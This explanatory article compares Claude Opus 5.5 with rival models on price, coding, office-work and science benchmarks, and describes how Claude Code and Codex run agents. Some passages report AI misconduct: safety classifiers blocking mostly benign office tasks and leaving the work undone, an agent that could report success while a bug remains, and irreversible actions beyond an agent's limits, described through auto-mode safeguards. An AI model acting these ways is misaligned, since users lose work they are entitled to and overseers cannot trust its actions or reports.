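Companies may reasonably pay Opus prices when far cheaper models are available, because a model that succeeds more often can cost less per finished task. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, and another costs $2 and succeeds 90% of the time. A finished task costs $2.50 with the first and $2.22 with the second. If a person also has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, those costs rise to $15.00 and $7.78. For routine work that every model gets right, the model with the cheapest tokens usually costs least.

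### The choice in December 2026

Anthropic followed Opus 5.5 with cheaper models within about two weeks. It launched Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September at $2 for input and $10 for output, the same prices as Sonnet 5, but said tasks would cost up to 30% less because the new model needs fewer tokens. Cache reads initially cost $0.20, the same as on Opus 5.5, and cache writes cost the usual quarter more than input, so the 100-step run was only 25% cheaper on Sonnet. On 7 October Anthropic cut Sonnet's cache reads to $0.10, and Sonnet 5.5 now costs half as much as Opus 5.5 however much a job uses the cache.

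Haiku 5.5 came out the same day at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5 and the same price as GPT-6 Luna. Prompts over 100,000 tokens cost five times as much. According to *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic also recommends the model as a *subagent*, which takes on one part of a larger job for Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. Dividing work this way can save a lot of money, since reading 90,000 tokens of files costs 36 cents on Opus 5.5 and just under one cent on Haiku 5.5.

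Fable 5.2 has replaced Fable 5.1 as the model above Opus. It leads Opus 5.5 by 2.0 points on Anthropic's index, less than the 2.8 points by which Opus 5.5 led Fable 5.1. That fits the advice in Anthropic's developer guide to start with Opus 5.5 for most other work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported that Google had scheduled a price rise for Gemini 4 Argon, to $4 and $20, on 1 December. Gemini 4 Argon would then cost the same as Opus 5.5.

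Anthropic raised subscribers' usage limits in September, including the five-hour limits, according to Reed (2026) in *Anthropic Pushes Sonnet 5.5 With Claude Opus 5.5 at 40% Lower Cost*. The five-hour limits cap how much subscribers can use Claude within a five-hour period, so they matter most to people who use it intensively for part of a day.

Since October, Max and Team subscribers have also received a monthly credit for running Claude from their own software at the per-token prices. On the two Max plans the credit equals the subscription price, $100 or $200, and Team customers share up to $500. A $100 credit pays for 25 of the 100-step runs on Opus 5.5, or 13 on Fable 5.1. Unused credit expires at the end of the month. Willison thought the credit was generous but that OpenAI still offered heavy users a better deal, because they can use their Codex subscription for personal programs.

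## Agentic coding results against GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1

A developer's real cost on Opus 5.5 depends on how often the model gets the work right. Anthropic's launch table had three agentic coding benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 4.0, CursorBench and FrontierCode. Terminal-Bench is the best known. In the original 2025 version, the agent got a written instruction, such as to build the Linux kernel from its source code, and a command line inside a container, a software environment closed off from the rest of the machine. When the agent stopped, automated tests checked the final state of the container, and the agent got credit only if every test passed. CursorBench comes from the company behind the code editor Cursor, and it runs each model inside the company's own harness.

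Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, lists the scores that Anthropic published for the new model and its predecessor.

| Test | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3% | 66.4% | 14.1 points |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 48.0% | 54.4% | 6.4 points |
| CursorBench 4.0 | 46.6% | 57.8% | 11.2 points |

Franzen listed all three among the tests on which Opus 5.5 had some of the highest scores of any Anthropic model, including Fable 5.1. These scores are comparable only with scores from the same versions of the tests. Opus 5 scored 70% on CursorBench 3.2, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and comparing that with Opus 5.5's 57.8% on a different version would make the new model look worse.

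### Whether the gains exceed the noise

Opus 5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 72% for its true success rate. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if someone repeated the test with other tasks of the same kind, since agents rarely do a task the same way twice and a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks.

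To compare two models, one has to combine their errors. If Opus 5's score is about as noisy as Opus 5.5's, then:

standard error of the gap = √(2.6² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.7 points

The 14.1-point gap is 3.8 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons, so Opus 5.5 is better at these tasks, probably by between 7 and 21 points.

By the same calculation, two models have to be about 7 points apart before the gap means much. If CursorBench and FrontierCode are as noisy as Terminal-Bench, the gain on CursorBench passes that threshold and the gain on FrontierCode falls just short. The threshold is a little strict, because both models attempted the same tasks and comparing them task by task would cancel some of the noise.

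The standard error doesn't account for differences in how the companies ran their tests. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench at xhigh effort, while Astra's figures come from OpenAI's own run at high effort. Each company defines its own effort levels, so it's unclear which model did more work per task. Some of Opus 5.5's tasks also went to weaker fallback models, which probably lowered its score. Even a gap of well over 7 points between the two scores could be partly due to these differences in setup.

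Maier worries instead that the Opus 5 scores may come from a low effort level, which would make the gains look bigger than they are. Anthropic did not say which level it used. Maier is most troubled by the result on Terminal-Bench-Science, a companion test of scientific workflows, where the score doubled from 29.0% to 58.7% within two months. Maier acknowledges having no evidence that Opus 5 was handicapped.

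Outside measurements of Opus 5 suggest that Anthropic didn't hold the older model back in its tests. The Terminal-Bench-Science team, which is led from Stanford University, got 30.0% for Opus 5 in Claude Code, a point more than Anthropic did. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's score differs from the public leaderboard's by half a point. Artificial Analysis got 49% at max effort on its harder version of the test, which supports the same conclusion. These checks don't cover FrontierCode or CursorBench, so Maier's question is still fair for those two.

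### How far a harness can move a score

The harness can affect a score more than any other factor discussed so far. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently agents learn the rules of games they have never seen. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two results for Astra from the same day. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set of games kept by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test. In OpenAI's own harness, it scored 99.9%.

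The 37.2-point difference between Astra's two scores is larger than the entire score of Opus 5, which led the field in July with 30.2%. The 62.7% is the right number for comparing models, because rivals in the same harness had the same help. The 99.9% is more useful to a company that wants to know what Astra can achieve with good engineering around it. Comparing one company's result in its best harness with another's in the standard harness would be misleading.

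ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a set of 98 tasks from scientific work, gives a better idea of the harness's usual effect because it includes models that ran in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The same model's scores in the two harnesses differed by about 6 to 15 points, which is more than many published leads of one coding model over another.

### Opus 5.5 and Astra in tests by outsiders

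Since the launch, researchers outside both companies have run the same tests on Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's models. The table draws on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), *Multi-step SWE* (2026), *FrontierCS 2* (2026), *Accelerate Bench* (2026) and a study of scientific programming described in EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol is a later version of GPT-6 Sol.

| Test | What the score measures | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
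|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | Credit earned on change requests | 67.3% | 63.7% | 46.5% | |
| *Multi-step SWE* | Long projects solved | 18.5% | 6.9% | | 10.1% |
| *FrontierCS 2* | Research code rebuilt and improved | 58% | 46% | | |
| *Accelerate Bench* | Success at speeding up programs | 59.4% | | | 49.2% |
| Scientific programming study | Expert solutions beaten | 86% | | | 81% |

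Opus 5.5 is ahead in every row, though several of the leads are within the noise.

ExpertCrowd-SWE has the fairest setup for comparing Opus 5.5 with Astra and Fable 5.1, and its tasks resemble ordinary engineering work. For each task, a practicing engineer writes a change request for a real open-source project, frozen at a particular version. The median request is 148 words, but the engineer's own solution typically changes 471 lines, so the agent has to work out most of the change from code it has never worked on. The 100 tasks cover 87 projects and 11 programming languages.

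Each task has its own grader, which awards partial credit against a weighted list of criteria. Programs that run the agent's code check most of these criteria. A solution fails if it has a fault that would lead the project's maintainers to reject the change outright, however good the rest is. Every model attempted each task five times in the same harness, which gave each model the kind of tool interface its developer uses.

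Under those conditions Opus 5.5 led Astra by 3.6 points, which is not statistically significant. Five attempts per task reduce the effect of luck in a single run, but there were only 100 tasks, and Astra might have done better on a different 100. The median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 depending on the model, and was only weakly related to the score.

Fable 5.1 came 20.8 points behind Opus 5.5 and 17.2 behind Astra. That is hard to square with earlier evidence, which had put Fable ahead of Astra at software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared the two on the research organization Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index. Astra led overall, by 166 to 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. (Epoch's scores aren't comparable with those on Anthropic's in-house version of the index.)

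Shortly before Opus 5.5 came out, Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) also ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. The firm licensed private code from companies and set tasks in it such as getting bills right or calculating taxes. Using private code is an advantage because the models can't have seen the solutions during training. But there were only ten tasks, with eight attempts at each, and Fable's score of 38.8% comes to 31 successes in 80 attempts. A single task that happened to suit one model could have changed the order.

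ExpertCrowd-SWE chose its final tasks by how difficult they were for current frontier models, which may explain Fable 5.1's poor results. If Fable 5.1 was among those models and Opus 5.5 was not, the selection would have removed tasks that Fable did well on and left Opus 5.5 unaffected. Fable may also just be worse at this kind of work. Either way, Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 "on most work" seems to hold for coding, and may even understate how well Opus 5.5 does there.

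### Long projects and code migrations

Multi-step SWE gives the agent a series of requests that build on its own earlier code, whereas most coding benchmarks end after one change. A bad design at the start can therefore spoil everything that follows. In about half of the 69 tasks, the agent starts from an empty or skeleton workspace and must first build a complete working system. One such system is a PHP 5.6 interpreter, which takes about 37,000 lines in the reference solution. Another is a server compatible with the Redis database, which takes 42,000.

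Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of these tasks (margin of error 11.6% to 25.7%), and Astra solved 6.9% (2.9% to 12.0%). The difference probably isn't luck, even though the ranges overlap slightly, because both models would have to be at unlikely ends of their ranges at once. If these are 95% ranges, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol is about 1.9 times, just under the usual threshold of 2.

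Each model had four attempts at every task, and Opus 5.5 solved 22 of the 69 tasks at least once, compared with 11 for Astra. This is the best evidence that Opus 5.5 is a better programmer than Astra, at least on long projects, though it is a very low score for a model that does so well elsewhere.

Anthropic also reports that one tester completed a 680,000-line migration in less than a day. That is more than 470 lines a minute, too fast for anyone to read, so the tester must have relied heavily on automated checks to know whether the migration had worked. One success also doesn't show how often such projects fail, and a company has an incentive to publish the one that went well.

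Thirteen of the Multi-step SWE tasks are migrations. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 19.2% of its attempts at them, the same rate as GPT-6.1 Sol, and Astra succeeded in 17.3%. Opus 5.5's lead comes entirely from the other 56 tasks, where it succeeded in about 18% of attempts, against 8% for Sol and between 4% and 5% for Astra. The benchmark's migrations may well be harder than the tester's, but the results on them are no evidence that Opus 5.5 is better than its rivals at migrations.

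### Making existing software faster

In Anthropic's test, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut a web app's load times. If the attempts were independent, the model's true success rate on that app is probably at least 87%. Because the test covered only one job on one app, it is weak evidence of how well the model would do on others.

Accelerate Bench tests the same skill on 32 programs. Opus 5.5 made at least 22 of them twice as fast or better. Its overall score was 10.2 points above GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model from another company, but each agent had only one attempt per task, and the true lead could be from 0.1 to 18.2 points. The OpenAI models also ran in Codex, while all the others ran in Claude Code. One model's scores in those two harnesses were far apart in SciWorkBench, so Claude Code could account for much of the lead.

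Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 67.4%. It beat every model from outside Anthropic by at least 13.4 points after the researchers allowed for noise. Its 8-point lead over Opus 5.5 is less certain because each model had only one attempt per task. But Sonnet costs half as much per token as Opus, so a developer who mainly wants faster programs should try it first.

### Beating the experts' own code

FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, starts from 48 published computer science papers whose authors released their code. The benchmark's creators delete the code for each paper's main contribution and leave everything it depends on. The agent then has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperforms the original. Because the original code still runs, most tasks have an exact standard to beat, and the agent's successive versions get scores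 while it works.

*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 3 December that Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks in Claude Code, the best result. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 26, Sonnet 5.5 passed 24 and Astra passed 22.

FrontierCS 2 can't settle whether Opus 5.5 is better than Astra, even though Opus 5.5 passed six more tasks, and it certainly can't rank Opus 5.5 against the two Geminis. Only tasks that one model passed and the other failed help compare them. If Opus 5.5 passed six tasks that Astra failed, and Astra passed none that Opus 5.5 failed, a split that lopsided would occur by chance only 3% of the time. If the split was seven to one, the figure is 7%, and it rises with every further task that only Astra passed. Two strong models from different companies almost certainly each pass some tasks that the other fails.

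The papers and their code were public, so a model may have seen some of them in training even if it can't look them up during the test. Remembering them would not be enough, because the agent has to improve on the original, but it would help.

The scientific programming study that EconoTimes described is similar and has 100 tasks. The agent starts with a working program and has up to 12 hours to edit or replace it, using development data to check its progress. Hidden test cases determine the final score. A model wins a task if its program scores higher than an expert's solution. Opus 5.5 won 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol won 81, GLM-5.3 won 67 and Grok 4.7 won 61.

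Each model attempted each task only once, so EconoTimes cautions that more trials would be needed to see how consistent the results are. Opus 5.5 led Sol by five tasks, but the study does not show that it is the better model. Even in the best case for Opus 5.5, where Sol solved no task that Opus 5.5 failed, chance would produce a five-to-nothing split about 6% of the time. Opus 5.5's lead of 19 tasks over GLM-5.3 is too large to put down to luck, even if GLM-5.3 solved all 14 tasks that Opus 5.5 failed.

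Opus 5.5's results against the experts are more impressive than its results against the other models. It beat the expert solution by more than five points on 72 tasks, so most of its wins weren't narrow. But it had to beat one particular program per task, which is easier than beating an expert with the same 12 hours and feedback. The study also left out research that requires physical experiments, new data or human judgment of the results. Agents do best when a computer can score their work, because they can try something, check the score and try again.

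### METR's measurements

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with access for 10 business days. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wrote the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic did not pay for the work.

METR published broader measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, which agrees with the results of the scientific programming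 study.

METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5, so on that trend it should handle tasks almost 50% longer. A large gain over Opus 5 was therefore to be expected in September, and Opus 5.5's own lead won't last long.

### Where the newer models stand

OpenAI's newer models have not clearly overtaken Opus 5.5 at coding. GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower in all three outside tests that included both models. None of these tests is decisive alone, and Opus 5.5's lead on Accelerate Bench is barely distinguishable from zero, but chance is unlikely to explain why it came out ahead in all three.

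In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering. They ranked it first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. Lee had found the same imbalance in the first GPT-6 Astra, which set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software.

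The first Astra beats Opus 5.5 on some agent tasks done through coding tools. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of robot tasks, Astra solved 33.6% of the 456 standard tests in Codex, and Opus 5.5 solved 25.0% in Claude Code. Fifty-four tasks also had a real-time version, and Astra solved 17 of these versions while Opus 5.5 solved 4.

Fable 5.2 leads on Anthropic's in-house index and is the model most likely to have passed Opus 5.5 at coding. Kan and colleagues called it smart but too expensive for many tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE has the most careful comparison of Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1, but it did not include Fable 5.2, so the size of Fable 5.2's advantage on ordinary engineering work is still unclear.

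## Results on office work, science and computer use

Automated tests can show whether a program works, but someone has to judge whether a budget or a legal memo is good, so results on office work depend on who judges it and what standard they use. Opus 5.5 has the highest rating of any model on one well-known test of office tasks, but it fails about four out of five real freelance projects.

### How GDPval-AA rates professional work

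OpenAI published GDPval, a set of tasks from ordinary professional jobs, in September 2025. Artificial Analysis uses 220 of them, from 44 occupations, in its own test, GDPval-AA. One example in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is a task for a touring band's audio technician, in which the agent has to draw a one-page stage plan with icons for the microphones, amplifiers and monitors, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. All models work in the same harness, with a command line and a web browser.

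The judges are AI models too. A panel of them compares two models' files for the same task, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the judges will prefer the higher-rated model's work:

share of comparisons won = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−gap ÷ 400</sup>)

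Equal ratings give each model a 50% win rate, a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model 64%, and a 200-point lead gives it 76%. *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) equated a lead of nearly 150 points with a win rate of about 70%, which fits the formula.

The table applies the formula to the current ratings, which include models released up to November 2026.

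| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 rating | How often judges should prefer Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 | 51% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 1856 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1767 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1730 | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Outside the top 15 | 69% or more |

The top five are effectively tied. The rating of Opus 5.5 has a margin of error of 26 points either way and the others have similar margins, so even its 36-point lead over Fable 5.2 could be chance. Its lead over Fable 5.1 is more certain. Allowing for both models' margins, judges should prefer Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 in 60% to 68% of comparisons. Anthropic's claim that the two models perform at the same level therefore understates Opus 5.5 on this kind of work.

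No OpenAI model is in the top 15, and Opus 5 is 15th with a rating of 1730. If Artificial Analysis has rated Astra on this version, Astra's rating is at most 1730.

Opus 5.5 scored 1866 at max effort and 1836 at xhigh. It does not appear in the top 15 at medium, the default setting, so people who never change the setting may get documents no better than those Opus 5 produced at max.

### What the ratings leave out

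Version 2 of the test set the rating of human experts' work at about 1000 points. Version 2.1 instead fixes one of DeepSeek's models at 1600, so its ratings compare models only with each other. Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 therefore doesn't show how its work compares with an accountant's.

AI judges may also share preferences with the models they judge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that AA-Briefcase, a newer office test, uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce this bias. A mixed panel doesn't help if all the judges rate a tidy layout highly and miss the same wrong figure. AA-Briefcase partly addresses that problem by grading presentation, analysis and task success separately.

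GDPval's age is another weakness. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's best models because OpenAI designed its tasks before agents were in common use. They have a rival benchmark to promote, but Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA from its overall index on 27 October and added Terminal-Bench-Science, a test on which Astra does very well.

Both changes should have helped Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed it five points behind Fable 5.1 on an older version of the index in early September. On the new version, Opus 5.5 still came first, but only by 58 to 57. Its lead doesn't depend on GDPval-AA, but one point is too little to call it the better model.

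### Work across business apps

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company that connects business software. The agent must complete an administrative office task across simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Programs check the final state of the apps, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version with 657 private tasks. Each task has objectives that the agent must achieve and guardrails against side effects. An agent that updates every customer record correctly but breaks one guardrail gets no credit for the task.

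OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists AutomationBench scores of 41.4% for Astra, 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 26.9% for Opus 5. Zapier tested Opus 5.5 during early access without fallback models, so every safeguard intervention counted as a failure. Anthropic says this made Opus 5.5's score lower than it would be in practice.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable for customers who have a fallback model switched on, but Zapier's method is the realistic one for those who don't. The tasks in Artificial Analysis' version come from finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, where dangerous requests should be rare. If Zapier's tasks are similar, most of the interventions were probably false alarms, which leave the customer's work undone.

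### Research workflows and exam questions

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 tasks from the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Experts in each field wrote them, and each task has its own automated tests. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, compared with 64.6% for Astra and 52.6% for Fable 5.1.

Each score has a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points, so the gap between any two models has a standard error of about 5 to 7. Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 5.9 points, and Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by 6.1. Both gaps are about one standard error, so the order of the three could easily change with a different set of tasks. Opus 5.5's gain over Opus 5, which scored about 30%, is more than four standard errors.

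Handing biology tasks to Opus 5, which scores half as high on this test, may have lowered Opus 5.5's score by a few points. If a tenth of the tasks were handed over, and they were of average difficulty, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 62% on its own.

OpenAI's figures also include two larger jumps than the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Fable rose from 21.4% with version 5 to 52.6% with version 5.1, and OpenAI's score rose from 22.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 64.6% with Astra. The quick doubling of the Opus score, which Maier found suspicious, is therefore not suspicious in itself.

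Humanity's Last Exam tests academic knowledge and reasoning with 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. OpenAI reports that, with tools, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, Opus 5 63.6% and Astra 57.2%. Franzen includes the exam among the tests on which Opus 5.5 had some of the highest scores of any Anthropic model, which would put its score close to or above Fable 5.1's.

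With that many questions, the standard error is about one point, so Anthropic's lead over Astra on the exam is much more certain statistically than Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench-Science. The results are compatible because answering a hard question and carrying out a research task are different skills. The research tasks are the better guide for a laboratory that wants an agent to process data, despite their larger standard error.

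### Computer use

In a computer-use test, the agent uses the same screens, menus and buttons as a person. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and Opus 5 scored 70.2% on a set of offline tasks from OSWorld 2.0, one of the main tests of this kind. The scores include credit for partly finished work.

Opus 5 scored only 2.4 points below Astra on OSWorld, and OpenAI calls Astra the world's best model at computer use. Anthropic reports in the system card that Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in computer use. A small gain on OSWorld would bring Opus 5.5 level with Astra.

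Scores from different companies are hard to compare on this test because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, while OpenAI's figures for Claude models use the official settings. Speed also matters more here than in most tests, because a person may be waiting for the computer. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

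### Freelance projects and other strict tests

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported success rates of about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

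Scores are also low on three other tests with demanding standards. One is SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, the 206-task benchmark on which GPT-6.2 Astra did badly at software engineering. It covers the fields that the research firm expects to earn AI companies the most money. The tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has 50 assignments, and an agent must meet 95% of the grading criteria to pass. The law edition covers work such as contract review and litigation support.

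| Test | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | About 21% | | About 21% | 41.3% |
| GDPx | 12.0% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.4% |
| DAYJOB Tax | 9.2% | 9.6% | 4.8% | |
| DAYJOB Law | 23.7% | | 36.6% | 26.5% |

Opus 5.5 had the best score on GDPx when the benchmark came out at the start of November, but its lead over Astra amounts to only about five tasks. Opus 5.5 came first in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, while Astra led in materials science and AI research. Kan and colleagues note that safety classifiers lowered both models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

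By 26 November, Kan and colleagues had tested the newer models, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%. Fable 5.2 was second.

The DAYJOB results suggest that office work involves several distinct skills. Opus 5.5 passed almost twice as many attempts as Astra in tax, but Astra was 12.9 points ahead in law. Sonnet 5.5, which costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, scored higher than it in both tax (10.8%) and law (26.8%).

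### Why the top-rated model fails most freelance projects

GDPval-AA measures which of two pieces of work is better, even if a client would reject both. The Remote Labor Index measures whether freelance work is good enough for a client to accept. The two can rank models differently. Fable 5.2 succeeds on about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 but scores slightly lower on GDPval-AA. Astra does as well as Opus 5.5 on freelance projects but isn't in GDPval-AA's top 15.

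Long projects also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent gets each part of a ten-part project right 86% of the time, and the parts are independent, it gets all ten right only 22% of the time. That is close to Opus 5.5's success rate on the index. In practice, an early mistake often causes later ones, as when a wrong measurement in a plan carries over into the cost estimate.

Even tests of long office projects may not show how an agent's early mistakes affect its later work. AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks and have thousands of source files, but the agent does each task in a separate run. Later tasks may come with standard versions of the earlier work, so a bad start doesn't spoil the rest. This makes the scores easier to interpret but the projects less realistic. Opus 5.5 solved only 18.5% of the tasks in Multi-step SWE, the coding test where agents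 have to build on their own earlier work.

The instructions for the band's stage plan also specify who plays what, where each monitor goes and how to number the outputs. Real clients leave much of this out because they assume it is obvious or haven't thought about it. A freelancer can ask, or may know from experience what such clients usually want. An agent that can't ask has to guess, and if it misunderstands the request, it fails however polished its work is. DAYJOB Law tests this directly by making the agent work out what the client needs.

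Handling files makes the work harder. The DAYJOB Tax assignments come with 1,789 files, about 36 per assignment, and the agent has to find issues in them that the client may have overlooked. Missing one form can make a whole tax return wrong. The agent also has to deliver the finished work in a format the client can open and edit, which is harder for a video or a building design than for a memo.

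How strictly a benchmark grades work may matter most. GDPx grades tasks pass or fail by default, and almost every model scores exactly zero on its finance and legal tasks. Kan and colleagues switched to partial credit to tell the models apart in those two fields. The models had evidently done some of the work correctly, but not enough to pass. Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, is even stricter. It gives no credit to a document that contains a serious fabrication, even if the document meets every criterion.

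A model with a low pass rate can still be useful for such work. A tax adviser may save hours with a draft that is 80% right, if finding the errors takes less time than starting from scratch. But a company that hands over whole projects is likely to see Opus 5.5 fail far more often than it would expect from the model's GDPval-AA rating.

### Clearer writing

Users had criticized Opus 5's writing, and Anthropic lists clearer communication among the improvements in Opus 5.5 on its product page. The company says the new model starts with what matters, avoids jargon and follows the user's own writing rules. After changing code, it is supposed to explain the changes in plain language so that engineers can review them quickly. After a long task, it should report what it did, what it found and what it needs next.

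People have complained about needlessly abstract phrasing in Claude's writing and about text that makes sense only to someone who followed the whole session. The second fault is especially a problem when Claude works as an agent, because someone who gives it a day's work may read only the final report, and can't catch a mistake in a report they don't understand.

The independent evidence that Opus 5.5 writes more clearly than Opus 5 is indirect. GDPval-AA's judges should prefer Opus 5.5's work about 69% of the time, and clearer writing may be part of the reason. But they would also prefer work with better analysis or fewer errors, and they see the finished files rather than the messages a user reads along the way. Artificial Analysis's AA-PersonalityBench measures how models communicate regardless of whether they are right. Comparing the two models on a test like that would provide much better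 evidence.

It is also hard to judge a model's ability from how pleasant it is to use. Kan and colleagues found OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to use, even though GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark. They think opinions of models on social media mostly reflect how agreeable a model is, because few users give it problems hard enough to find its limits.

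## Claude Code and OpenAI Codex after the September releases

Developers mostly use these models through a coding tool, either Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex for OpenAI's. In *Claude Code or Codex?*, Imoh (2026) compared the two after using both and found their core features similar. With either tool, the model can read through a project's code, change it, run programs and correct mistakes over a job of many steps.

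### From a request to a finished change

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to an online shop that charges for delivery twice when a customer changes address. The model can't open a file or run a program. It writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record, and the model reads the longer record and picks the next step. The work usually goes like this:

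1. The model searches the repository (the project's code and its history) for anything to do with delivery charges, and reads the files it finds.
2. It plans the change. On a large job it may show the developer the plan first.
3. It edits the files.
4. It runs the project's tests. Say one fails because the invoice code relied on the old total.
5. It reads the error message, corrects the invoice code and runs the tests again.
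6. When the tests pass, it stops and reports what it changed.

Before any step that could do damage, the harness may ask the developer for permission.

Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that the effort level controls how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before it checks back with the developer. At low effort, the model might never look at the invoice code and so miss a bug its change causes there. The tests in this example would catch the bug, but without a test for invoices, the model could report success and leave it in place.

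### Where the code runs and who approves it

Imoh recommends Claude Code to people who want to work closely with the agent in a terminal, and Codex to people who would rather hand tasks to cloud environments and run several agents at once. This distinction reflects how people tend to use the tools more than what the tools can do. Codex has had a command-line version since April 2025, and Claude Code also runs in the cloud. In April, Claude Code's weekly release notes listed cloud agents that start on a schedule or after a GitHub event (Anthropic, 2026). In August, Anthropic launched a public beta that lets companies run cloud sessions on their own infrastructure.

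An agent running on the developer's own machine can use or destroy the local database and any changes not yet saved to the repository. In a cloud environment, a mistake damages only a copy, but someone has to set up the environment so that the tests run there.

Codex and Claude Code originally had different safeguards against risky actions. In the first command-line version of Codex, an agent working without approvals could write only inside the project folder and had no network access. Claude Code instead asked the user to approve actions, which is safe only as long as people read the prompts. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate automated check lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones. This check is not one of the classifiers that guard against misuse. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August.

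Auto mode blocks commands that would discard local work, unless the developer asked for that. It also asks before running a delete command whose target depends on an unset value, because such a command can delete the wrong folder. Organizations can add rules that override every exception. This approach fails when the check misjudges an action. Confinement limits the damage even when nobody notices the danger, but it also hinders harmless actions such as downloading a library.

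With fewer prompts, the model's own restraint matters more. Anthropic says that in its own tests, Opus 5.5 was much less likely than the company's recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the limits it was given.

### Parallel agents and long sessions

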